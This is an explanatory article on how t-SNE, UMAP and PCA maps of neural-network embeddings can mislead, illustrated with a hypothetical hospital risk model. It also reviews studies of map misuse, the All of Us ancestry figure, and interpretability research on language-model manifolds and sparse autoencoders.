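Two data sets with nearly identical distances can also have very different t-SNE maps. Shrinking all the distances in a data set by the same factor doesn't change its map either, because every σ shrinks to match. For example, dividing squared distances of 1 and 9 by 1,000 and then adding 1 gives 1.001 and 1.009. Doing this to any two data sets, however different their maps, could bring every squared distance in both within 1% of 1, and each would keep its own map. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 almost equidistant points, where changes of no more than 1% produced strikingly different maps.

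Adding a single point can also erase the separation between clusters. In one experiment, t-SNE separated 400 points drawn from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, as expected. When one more point was added at the average position of all the others, the separation disappeared from the map. In data like these, the average is closer to every point than the points are to each other. If the points are all one unit apart, the average is only about 0.71 units from each. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point and takes up affinity that used to hold the clusters together.

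The proof of this effect covers only a perplexity of 1, where all of each point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. In the experiments, similar damage occurred at normal settings. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters. An ordinary patient's data point is unlikely to fall so close to the centre of data like these, so a hospital probably wouldn't encounter this effect by accident.

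With the same data and settings, t-SNE may be able to stop at many different maps. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data that look the same from every direction around a centre and so have no clusters. They constructed infinitely many maps at which t-SNE would stop adjusting, some of them with spurious clusters. The main result depends on two unproved conjectures, and a stopping point isn't necessarily stable, so real software might move away from many of these maps. They also observed that a better (lower) value of t-SNE's objective can go with a worse picture, so running the software ten times and keeping the best-scoring map is not a reliable safeguard.

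### Limits on every method

No method, t-SNE or any other, can always show on a flat map which patients resemble each other and which do not. Suppose one patient has mild forms of six different illnesses and therefore resembles six other patients, none of whom resemble each other. A faithful map would put those six patients' dots within some distance r of the first patient's dot and more than r from one another. Seen from the first patient's dot, any two of the six would have to be more than 60 degrees apart. Six such gaps add up to more than a full circle, so at most five dots fit.

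Snoeck and colleagues generalise this kind of argument. Their input is a list of which patients are neighbours, with no distances. A map preserves the list if one cut-off r works for the whole page, with all neighbours closer than r and all other pairs at least r apart. They prove that for n patients, all but a fraction 2^(−n) of the possible lists need a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to n. For 10,000 patients the minimum is about 666. (They measure dimension by how many half-size balls it takes to cover a ball, which gives a page the value 3.)

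They also consider a looser standard, in which non-neighbours need only be at least αr apart for some α below 1, and the map can use any consistent notion of distance. The required dimension then grows only with the logarithm of n, but it still eventually exceeds any fixed number. Lists in which everyone has the same small number of neighbours usually have this problem too. Most lists with pronounced clusters also have it, unless nearly all the members of each cluster are neighbours of one another.

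There are three reasons not to apply these results directly to a hospital's map. The first theorem counts all possible lists equally, which amounts to tossing a coin for each pair of patients, so a typical patient has half the hospital as neighbours. A map also fails if it misplaces even one pair, and Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of neighbourhoods a flat map could keep. Finally, the looser bound grows so slowly that, with α = 0.5, it rules out a flat map only above about 67 million patients, though the bound is conservative and much smaller collections may also fail.

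The best defense of maps is that real embeddings aren't typical inputs. Two patients who both resemble A will often resemble each other, a pattern that coin tosses don't reproduce. A network's embeddings may also lie close to a curved surface with only a few dimensions, even if the layer has a thousand units. The surface's number of dimensions is called the intrinsic dimension. If it is two, and the surface unrolls without tearing, the embeddings can fit on a page.

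In Li and Mossel's tests, t-SNE's maps got worse as the intrinsic dimension of the data rose. When they sampled points from a circle, t-SNE cut it open but kept most of the structure. On an ordinary sphere, the map was worse but neighbourhoods were still recognisable. On a sphere in five dimensions, t-SNE drew many points beside others that were not close to them in the data, and in 20 dimensions it did worse again. Low intrinsic dimension would also rule out the most extreme impostors, because thousands of points can't be nearly equidistant in a few dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues list data on low-dimensional surfaces as an open question for their theory. No theorem can give the intrinsic dimension of a particular network's embeddings in advance, so someone has to estimate it from the embeddings themselves.

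### A patient who resembles nobody

One of Bergam and colleagues' theorems concerns outliers. It holds for every input, whatever its intrinsic dimension, and is the most worrying of their theorems for the doctor on the ward.

Suppose A has a rare disease that none of the training patients had, and the invented layer has a fourth unit with an activation of 100 for A and 0 for everyone else. A is now at a distance of about 100 from both B and C. If the readout gives the new unit no weight, A still scores 0.82. The score is most doubtful for patients like A, because the training data included no outcomes for anyone with the disease.

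The new unit adds 10,000 to the squared distance between A and every other patient. This constant cancels from A's affinities as before, so they remain 0.86 for C and 0.14 for B. In a large collection, the other patients' affinities for A would drop to almost nothing. But t-SNE averages each pair's affinities in both directions, so A's own affinities still pull its dot towards the patients A would have resembled without the disease.

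A t-SNE map can't show an extreme outlier as extreme. Each patient's own affinities add up to 1, even for a patient who is far from everyone, so with 1,000 patients, A's averaged affinities must add up to at least 0.0005. If all the other dots fit in a space 10 units wide and A's dot were 100 units away, the affinities on the page between A's dot and the rest would add up to about 0.00001 at most. The pull would then be far stronger than the push, and A's dot would move back towards the other dots.

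Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how isolated a single point can appear on a t-SNE map. They measure isolation by taking the widest empty gap that separates the point from all the rest and dividing it by the width of the rest, or by 1 if that width is less than 1. This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the data, but on a finished t-SNE map of a large collection it can't exceed about 3.27.

Real maps come nowhere near that bound, which would allow an outlier to sit three times the width of the whole map away from the other points, where it would be obvious. In the experiments, t-SNE seldom gave an outlier a ratio above 0.2, and sometimes placed it among the other points. In one test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, where t-SNE more often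 left them at the edge. That fits UMAP's rule of giving every nearest neighbour full weight.

So if the hospital's map shows A inside a cluster of patients who later became very ill, there are at least two possible reasons. A may be like them, or A may be unlike any other patient and the software had to put the dot somewhere. The doctor can't tell from the map which reason applies.

PCA is better for spotting outliers, but it could miss A. Among 10,000 patients, A's activation of 100 adds only about 1 to the total variance, which may not be enough to influence the first two components. Calculating A's distance to the nearest other patients in activation space is a more direct check and needs no map. If that distance is 100 when most patients have a neighbour within 5, the hospital should treat A's score with suspicion. Even this check only works if what is unusual about A reaches the embedding,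 since earlier layers may discard it.

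## Measured distortion, and how people read the plots

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can badly misstate how clustered some data are, but a hospital needs to know how distorted its own map is. An analyst can measure this by comparing each patient's neighbours on the map with their neighbours in activation space.

### Grading a map

Suppose a collection has 11 patients and the analyst checks patient A's three nearest neighbours. The table shows invented ranks for five of the other ten patients, based on how close they are to A.

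| Patient | Rank in activation space | Rank on the map |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 |

A's true neighbours are C, D and E. The map places C, F and B closest to A, so it keeps one of the three, a share of 0.33. That is hardly better than chance, since dots scattered at random would keep a share of 0.30 on average.

Trustworthiness penalises each false neighbour by how many places it truly ranks outside the top three. F is really A's fourth-nearest patient, one place outside, and B is the ninth, six places outside, so the penalty is 1 + 6 = 7. The worst possible map would show A beside the patients ranked 8, 9 and 10, for a penalty of 5 + 6 + 7 = 18. A's trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 7/18 = 0.61.

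Continuity does the same for missing neighbours. D has slipped to fifth place on the map and E to fourth, which gives a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3 and a continuity of 1 − 3/18 = 0.83. With n patients and k neighbours (k less than half of n), the largest possible penalty for either measure is

k(2n − 3k − 1) / 2

and the score for the whole map is the average over all patients.

B counts as an error even though it has the same risk score as A, because these measures only test whether the map is faithful to activation space.

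The scores can also make a map look better than it is. In a collection of 10,000 patients with k = 10, the largest possible penalty for one patient is 99,845. If a patient's ten neighbours on the map rank 101st to 110th in the original data, the penalty is 955, so that patient's trustworthiness is 0.99 even though the map has kept none of the ten true neighbours. Randomly scattered dots would score about 0.5, not 0.

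Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, argue that such numbers help to compare maps but hardly help to judge a single one. De Bodt and colleagues agree, because the best possible score for a map of the same data is usually unknown.

### Tests on data with known structure

In their review, de Bodt and colleagues evaluated six methods on four data sets. They measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that a map kept, and the correlation between distances on the map and distances in the original data. t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) had the highest distance correlations. MDS is an older method designed to preserve every distance at once. The ranking therefore depends on what the analyst wants to preserve.

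One of the data sets has a known order that a good map should show. It contains 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue, sampled at ages from 0 to 120 days. The cells followed a path of development on the PHATE map, and the first component of Laplacian eigenmaps also tracked age. UMAP, and especially t-SNE, showed separate clusters and hid the continuous development.

On 23,800 mouse brain cells, PCA and MDS clearly showed three major classes. UMAP and t-SNE showed about a dozen well-separated families, which is useful detail, but did not show how those families group into classes.

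The data set most like a hospital's embeddings consisted of 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers. PCA and MDS produced a blur, and the first two principal components held less than 7% of the variance. t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics, such as mathematics and video games. The colours favour UMAP somewhat, because they mark clusters that software had found on the UMAP map itself. The review warns against using those clusters for further analysis.

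Biologists have argued about this because maps of single cells are common in their journals. Chari and Pachter (2023) attacked the practice in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, describe them as arguing that t-SNE and UMAP maps are as arbitrary and misleading as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant, and reply that the maps do make sense. But de Bodt and colleagues list the work of Lause and colleagues among the benchmarks that found the same split as the review, with t-SNE best at preserving neighbours and PCA and MDS best at preserving overall distances. So even the defenders' results don't support reading meaning into the distance between two far-apart clusters.

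### Finding the source of a bad map

When a map doesn't show an expected group, the cause may be the data or the drawing. Van der Hoorn and colleagues separate the two by grading the links between patients before the software places any dots. If the links don't group those patients together, no arrangement of the dots can be expected to show the group.

They use two scores, and both require a label for every patient. Precision is the share of a patient's total link weight that goes to others with the same label. Recall is the share of patients with the same label to whom the patient has any link.

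Patients A, B and C can be labelled by whether the alarm went off, as it did for A and B but not for C. In the earlier t-SNE example, the link between A and B had a weight of 0.167, and the link between A and C had a weight of 0.287. A's precision is 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.287) = 0.37. A's recall is 1, since A has a link to B, the only other flagged patient. Most of the pull on A's dot comes from C. If the finished map puts A beside C, the cause is the embeddings and the chosen perplexity, so rerunning the software from another starting arrangement is unlikely to help.

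Van der Hoorn and colleagues also propose using these scores to choose settings such as the perplexity. That is reasonable for someone who already knows that the groups are real, but risky for anyone else, because a map's agreement with the labels is very weak evidence when the map was tuned to produce it.

Quality also varies across a single map, and an average hides this. De Bodt and colleagues therefore want software to colour each dot by how well the map preserves that dot's surroundings. On such a map, A's 0.61 would stand out even if the average were 0.95. The doctor would then know that A's apparent neighbours are unreliable, but would still not know who the real ones are.

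### What researchers use maps for

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business in detail, and reports that researchers most often used the map as confirmation. The usual defence of an imperfect map, that it only suggests ideas which researchers then test by other means, does not describe this use. In one physics paper, researchers took separate clusters on a PCA plot as proof that an electronic "tongue" could identify which flowers a honey came from.

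This practice is safer with PCA than with the other methods. Because PCA's axes are weighted sums of the original variables, two groups that a straight line separates on the plot are also separate in the full data, at least for the samples plotted. A gap on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not guarantee this. Overlap on a PCA plot is weak evidence that groups overlap in the full data, because they may separate along a later component. In a chemistry paper on turmeric, PCA could not clearly distinguish three species, and the researchers then used a supervised method that produced three distinct groups. Bevilacqua and Bro showed that methods of this family can separate the samples used for fitting and then fail on new ones.

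Another common pattern, especially in biology, was to check the map against a known difference before exploring it. Researchers studying scarred lungs first checked that abnormal and normal tissue separated on a t-SNE map. They then recoloured the map by two proteins of interest and looked for differences. The first step builds confidence in the map, but one known difference showing up as expected doesn't show that the rest of the layout is right.

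Cashman and colleagues also recorded what the papers' text asked readers to see:

| What the text interprets | Share of the 71 papers |
|---|---|
| Several clusters compared | 65% |
| Regions or axes of the whole map | 48% |
| Links with a further variable | 41% |
| A single cluster | 32% |
| A single point | 13% |
| Several individual points | 11% |
| Outliers | 7% |

The doctor on A's ward wants to interpret a single point, which researchers seldom do in published papers. They most commonly compared clusters, and often relied on distances between clusters that the maps don't preserve. The sample is small and includes only papers with more than five citations, so it may not represent everyday practice.

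Even specialists in visual data analysis often use these methods for the wrong tasks. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers from that field in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They treated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA and MDS as suitable for judging distances, densities and how well classes separate. They counted using a method for the wrong kind of task as misuse. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and researchers routinely applied both to tasks that suit PCA or MDS. Around half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method.

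Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who regularly make such maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture with well-separated groups that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at. Four of the 12 had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Twelve interviews can't establish how common these practices are, but a hospital that receives an attractive map from a vendor should ask how many other maps the vendor made first.

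### How well people read clusters

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), Xia, Zhang and colleagues tested how 60 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, read these maps. They mapped each of eight data sets with 12 methods, making 96 maps. Every participant worked through all 96 for each of four tasks, circling groups of dots with a lasso tool.

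In the first task, participants circled every well-separated cluster they could see among plain grey dots. The researchers matched each circled group to a true class, then calculated the share of circled dots that belonged to that class (precision) and the share of all dots that participants had captured correctly (recall). UMAP scored 89% on both measures and t-SNE 85%, better than the other ten methods.

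The second task is closer to the doctor's. Participants had to circle the cluster that a single red dot belonged to. Xia and colleagues made this hard by choosing a point near the edge of its cluster in the original data. On UMAP and t-SNE maps, about 86% and 85% of the circled dots came from the red dot's true class. Participants took about four seconds on average. An error of about 15% may be tolerable for exploring data, but it is large if a doctor plans to use the surrounding dots as similar cases.

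No method performed best on all four tasks. Linear methods such as PCA did better when participants had to pick the densest cluster, which makes sense because t-SNE uses a separate distance scale for each point.

These results are probably close to the best that readers can do. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose classes at least one method could visibly separate. Another 20 people had already picked the best settings for each map, and they had been told the number and size of the true classes. A hospital exploring its own embeddings can't choose settings this way because it doesn't know the true classes. Every data set contained between three and eight real classes, so the experiment can't show how often people see clusters in data that have none.

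The study also didn't test outliers, although Jeon and colleagues cite it as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are the best methods for finding them. Its red-dot task came closest, but every red dot belonged to a class. When Bergam and colleagues tested points far from all the others, t-SNE and UMAP tended to hide them. Jeon and colleagues' guideline therefore looks unsafe to follow for a doctor worried that A resembles no other patient.

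Few other experiments have tested how people read these maps. De Bodt and colleagues summarise several. People tended to ignore what a method was designed to preserve and to prefer eye-catching maps, partly because the classes looked well separated. Novices preferred gradual structures, while experts adjusted their preference to the data. Together, these habits favour the map with the clearest gaps, which may not be the most faithful.

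### The All of Us figure

In February 2024, a map of this kind caused a public dispute. It appeared in a *Nature* paper from All of Us, an American research programme that aims to recruit a million people, with a focus on groups that genetic research has neglected. *What it means to abandon race in science?* (Yudell and Hammonds, 2024) notes that the map, a UMAP figure entitled "Genetic ancestry in All of Us", divided the participants into six racial groups. Its distinct coloured blobs suggested to many readers that humanity falls into genetically separate races.

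Geneticists objected at once. In Nature's *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, the bioinformatician Ewan Birney warned that many people would take the figure as evidence that race and genetics closely align. The statistical geneticist Roshni Patel pointed out that genetic variation is a continuum with no objective dividing lines. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024), a blog post that collected reactions, quotes Birney calling the blobs' distinctness "an artefact/feature of UMAP". It also quotes Lior Pachter, the critic of single-cell maps, whose first criticism was that the figure's legend listed race, ethnicity and ancestry together, although race and ethnicity were self-reported.

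Alexander Bick, one of the paper's authors, conceded to *Nature* that the figure "fell short of our intended goal", but did not plan to submit a correction.

De Bodt and colleagues' review includes a similar map, which helps to explain how the blobs arise. They used the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations worldwide. UMAP and t-SNE drew clusters of people with recent ancestry in common. A child whose parents come from different continents may be placed in one parent's cluster instead of between the two, so the map can exaggerate the separation. PCA showed more continuous variation, with people from Central and South America, many of whom have recent European, African and indigenous ancestry, lying between other groups. The PCA plot was also incomplete. Its two components captured only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped in the plot were separated by the third component.

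Live Science reported on a later study of All of Us participants' genetic data in *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*. The study found that genetic gradients cut across racial and ethnic categories and that most genetic variation lay within the groups, not between them, neither of which the blobs showed well.

The child's position on the map matters most for A. If A has features of both heart failure and a serious infection, A's dot might sit well inside the infection cluster, with nothing on the map to suggest heart failure. The doctor could then get a clear but incomplete account of the patient.

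### Checks before relying on a map

Experts disagree about how much of this is the fault of the maps. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, accepts UMAP as a powerful tool for exploring data but wants the plots kept out of publications. De Bodt and colleagues think that publishing them makes research more transparent, since few readers will download the data. Their review isn't a neutral verdict on the methods, because its 21 authors include UMAP's inventor Leland McInnes and Kobak from the reply to Chari and Pachter. They still advise against using any two- or three-dimensional map to support a definitive scientific statement, and their stake in the methods makes that advice more telling.

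The easiest check for a hospital is to redraw the map with several methods, settings and seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices. A cluster that disappears when the seed changes can be ignored. Surviving a change of seed is only weak evidence for a cluster, because every run of t-SNE at the same perplexity starts from the same affinities and shares any error in them. A PCA or PHATE map is a better check than ten more t-SNE maps. The analyst should report all the settings tried and the software version. Irizarry had to rerun the code for his own post with updated packages and make sure that UMAP treated its input as a table of distances.

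Questions about A's neighbours should be answered from the embeddings themselves. A computer can list the ten patients nearest to A in activation space, with their distances, scores and outcomes, faster than it can draw a map. De Bodt and colleagues likewise recommend looking for clusters in the higher-dimensional data, using the flat map only to display them, and then testing any resulting idea independently. A hospital would preferably run that test on patients who weren't on the map.

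If the hospital still wants to show the doctor a map, it should print a quality score beside it. The share of neighbours kept is the easiest score to understand, if the hospital also gives the number of neighbours and the score that randomly placed dots would get. The hospital should also print A's own score next to A's dot, because the map could have misplaced A even if the average score is excellent.

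## What maps of trained networks have shown

How to interpret a map that passes these checks depends on the kind of structure it shows. Researchers mostly report clusters, directions and manifolds. A cluster is a set of inputs whose embeddings lie closer to one another than to the rest, so if A falls in one, A probably shares something with its members. A direction is a straight line in activation space along which some property increases, so A's position along it indicates how much of that property A has. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which related inputs lie in order, and the order may form a loop, as it does for the days of the week.

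### Clusters of skin lesions and diagnoses

An early medical example is a t-SNE map in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, which Andre Esteva and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a network on about 130,000 images of skin conditions, then mapped its embeddings of 932 test photographs that it had not seen before and that had biopsy-proven diagnoses. Benign and malignant growths formed fairly distinct clusters, and melanomas lay apart from ordinary moles. The embeddings came from the network's last hidden layer, so the map was close to a plot of its diagnoses. It confirmed that the network distinguished melanomas from moles but did not show what in the photographs made the difference.

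In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues tried to show what a network responds to by replacing the dots on a map of its embeddings with pictures. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. They saved the embedding of one random patch from each photograph and used UMAP to place the patches on a page. Then they laid a grid over the page, averaged the embeddings in each square and had software generate an image that would produce roughly that average. The resulting map has regions of fur, eyes, wheels or water.

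The atlas suggested, for instance, that InceptionV1 distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. To confirm this, Carter and colleagues needed to test the network on an altered photograph. When they pasted noodles into a picture of a frying pan, the network's answer changed to wok.

A recent medical map shows diseases instead of patients. It comes from Delphi-2M, a model that Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, 2025). Delphi-2M works like a small language model, but it processes a person's diagnoses in order of age and estimates the future rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its training data came from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

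The network learns a list of numbers for each diagnosis, and the researchers drew a UMAP map of those lists. Diagnoses from the same chapter of the international disease classification tended to lie together, although the network received only the individual codes. The researchers took this as a sign that it had learned which diseases tend to occur in the same people. That is reasonable, but the records also reflect how doctors look for and code illnesses. Patient A has no dot on this map. The map could show the doctor that the network treats two of A's diagnoses as similar, but not how it represented A's whole history.

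### Directions

Research on language models has focused more on directions than on clusters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that an embedding is a sum of steps along several directions, where each direction stands for one concept and the length of the step gives that concept's strength.

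A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the example of averaging a model's embeddings of several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that people can read networks.

The method can easily pick up differences that don't affect the model's scores. In the invented ward model, A (2, 1, 3) and B (2, 1, 9) set off the alarm and C (1, 2, 3) did not. The average of A and B is (2, 1, 6), and subtracting C gives (1, −1, 3). This "alarm direction" lies mostly along the third coordinate, which has no effect on any score. The readout's real direction is (1, −1, 0). With thousands of patients, an accident like B's high third coordinate would average out, but a systematic difference between flagged and unflagged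 patients on that coordinate would not. Such a difference might arise if sicker patients more often go through one particular scanner.

### Loops and curves

Concepts in a language model can lie along curves or surfaces rather than straight lines. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer gives every token an embedding. Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences from a template, varying only one thing, such as the day of the week or the temperature. They collected the embeddings from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and plotted them using PCA. The days lay in order around a loop. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness, with hue running around the bowl. Temperatures and ages followed smooth curves.

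A loop suits a cycle because it keeps every neighbouring pair equally close. If you place the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, January is 0.52 from both February and December, and 2 from July. On a straight line with the months one unit apart, December would be 11 units from January, farther than any other month. Goodfire's explanation for the loop is that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, and a network trained to predict text learns embeddings that reflect this.

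Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" and cites dozens of papers, including studies of years in history, the tree of life in a network trained on genomes, and Alzheimer's biomarkers that form a curve in another biological model. Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, are more careful about the word "manifold". They say it is partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real embeddings meet the mathematical definition.

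Almost nothing varied in these sentences except the chosen concept, so PCA was likely to show it. In ordinary text, the loop of days might account for a tiny share of the variance and never appear in the first few components. The map shows that the loop exists when everything else is held nearly constant. Bhalla and colleagues also found that moving embeddings along such curves smoothly changed the model's output, which is evidence that the model uses the loop.

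A network can also arrange what it stores in a neat loop that is wrong for the task. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" June is month 6, so the sum is 10 and the answer is October. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it was right only 36.3% of the time across all sums up to 96, most of which require wrapping past December.

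Earlier research, which Todd and colleagues build on, found that the model adds months in the same way as ordinary numbers, using circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. It does this even though a loop of twelve months looks ideal for the task. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a point, although the fourth month is April and the fourteenth is February. Someone who had seen only the loop of months would probably have guessed the wrong mechanism.

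Todd and colleagues also measured how well the model's embeddings fit ideal circles and found only a partial fit. After they trained the model further on the correct answers, the fit for the base-10 circles improved by an average of 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.04 for circles with other periods. Published plots of circles and helices can therefore look tidier than the embeddings of individual inputs.

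### How a language model counts characters

The most detailed account of a curve inside a language model concerns the mundane skill of predicting where each line will break in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They work at Anthropic, the company that made the model, and first published the research in October 2025.

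A language model receives only a sequence of token numbers, so it can't see when a line is nearly full. It has to count the characters so far, work out the line width from earlier lines, calculate how many characters are left and compare that with the length of the next word. In one test sentence, the line had 42 characters and the limit was 50, leaving eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

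To find where the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer-2 embeddings of all tokens at that position in a line. They ran PCA on the 150 averages, and the first six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages formed a helix-like curve, in order of count. In the next three, the same curve twisted in a more complicated way.

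A linear probe, a small model that predicts the count from a weighted sum of activations, would have missed the curve. The one Gurnee and colleagues trained accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the true counts, but a probe can be this accurate even when the counts don't lie along a straight line. On a spiral staircase, for example, a person's height above the ground tells you which step they are on, even though the steps wind around. A linear probe can likewise predict the count from position along a single direction without detecting the curve.

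Gurnee and colleagues explain why the winding is useful. If the 150 counts lay along a straight line, with neighbours far enough apart to distinguish reliably, the last would be 149 gaps from the first. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a small space.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. The model has a second curve for the width of the previous line. An attention head, one part of the network, in effect rotates the two curves until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the best match between a count and a width has a cosine similarity of about 0.25, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Afterward, the best matches are close to 1, so the head responds strongly when the line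 is nearly full.

Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from averages and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank the first as the more likely break 91% of the time.

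This comes close to the explanation the doctor wants, because it follows one decision from input to output through quantities a person can understand. The case was also favourable, because the researchers knew the exact count for every token and could produce as much text as they liked. They say the approach takes a lot of researcher time, and that it is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are harder to put on a scale. A hospital could look for a curve of age or breathing rate in its own model, but it wouldn't know to look for a variable nobody had thought of.

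The smooth curve also consists of averages. When probes estimated the count for individual tokens, their typical error was about five characters, which can be enough to give the wrong answer about whether "aluminum" fits.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Such concepts are hard to find by examining single units, because many units seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts in a layer than the layer has units.

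Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the difference. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two concepts along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The first unit responds to both concepts, so it is polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the two directions are perpendicular. Storing a third concept would require superposition, since no third direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both.

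An SAE is a second network, trained on the first one's embeddings. In the form that Bhalla and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Collect the embeddings x that one layer gives to a very large number of inputs.
2. Multiply each x by a table of learned weights W and replace any negative results with zero. This produces a list z with many more entries than x. Each entry is the strength of one feature.
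3. Rebuild the embedding. Every feature has its own direction, one row of a learned dictionary D. Multiply each direction by the feature's strength and add them up to get zD.
4. Adjust W and D to minimise ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z). The first part is the error in the rebuilt embedding, and R(z) is a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active.
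5. For each feature, examine the inputs that activate it most strongly and write a label for what they share. A language model usually does this, because there are too many features for people to label.

Suppose an SAE for the ward model rebuilds A's embedding from two features out of a dictionary of 20:

(2, 1, 3) ≈ 2.24 × (0.89, 0.45, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1)

The readout subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so the first feature adds about 2.24 × (0.89 − 0.45), or 1, to A's z, and the second feature adds nothing. Adding the fixed 0.5 brings z to 1.5, which gives A's score. If the patients with the highest values of the first feature all had rapidly worsening breathing, the doctor would have something like a reason for the flag.

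Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many readable features in this way from a very small language model. The method has also worked on images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the network from the Activation Atlas. Earlier researchers had found units that detect curves at various angles, but some angles seemed to be missing. The SAE found features for missing angles.

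SAEs have serious weaknesses. They rebuild the embedding only approximately. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that accounted for more than 85% of the variance, but the missing part could still matter to a readout, as it did when PCA dropped the direction that separated A from C. SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also do well on common quality measures, perhaps because the structure was already in the text. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the Stanford website, points out that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts in language models.

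### Twenty-three labels for a set of rhymes

Goodfire's main objection is that SAEs use straight directions to describe curves. Its example is a region of a language model's activation space in which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Words like "door" are at one end, near-rhymes like "car" are farther along, and poor rhymes like "wire" are at the other end.

An SAE needed 23 features to rebuild this region, and their automatic labels don't mention rhyme. They include:

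- words beginning with "Hor"
- the word "correlation" and related statistical terms
- words beginning with "morph"
- names for the parties in legal opinions, such as "Petitioner"
- descriptions of right triangles
- boundaries between tags in web code

Goodfire says that SAEs "shatter" a manifold into small pieces that appear unrelated. The example supports this only partly. Of the 23 labels, 17 name a word or fragment that contains the letters "or", so someone who saw the labels side by side would soon suspect a connection. They might well think the connection was spelling, especially since many of the labels are about how words begin. But someone who looked up only one feature, such as the one for right triangles, could not discover the rhymes.

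Bhalla and colleagues tested the problem more systematically by training five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has units. In the best case, a curve that fits in three dimensions would need only three features, the same three for every point. In the worst case, every point would have its own feature. The real SAEs fell in between. They used many more features than a curve had dimensions, and these features partly overlapped, which the researchers call dilution. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to a decade, and others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

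In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled as cold weather is active at one end of the temperature curve and a feature labelled as extreme heat at the other. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale. A ward model might likewise have one feature for slightly fast breathing and another for very fast breathing. As a patient got worse, the first would fade and the second would become active, and a doctor reading the labels might think the model had found a new problem.

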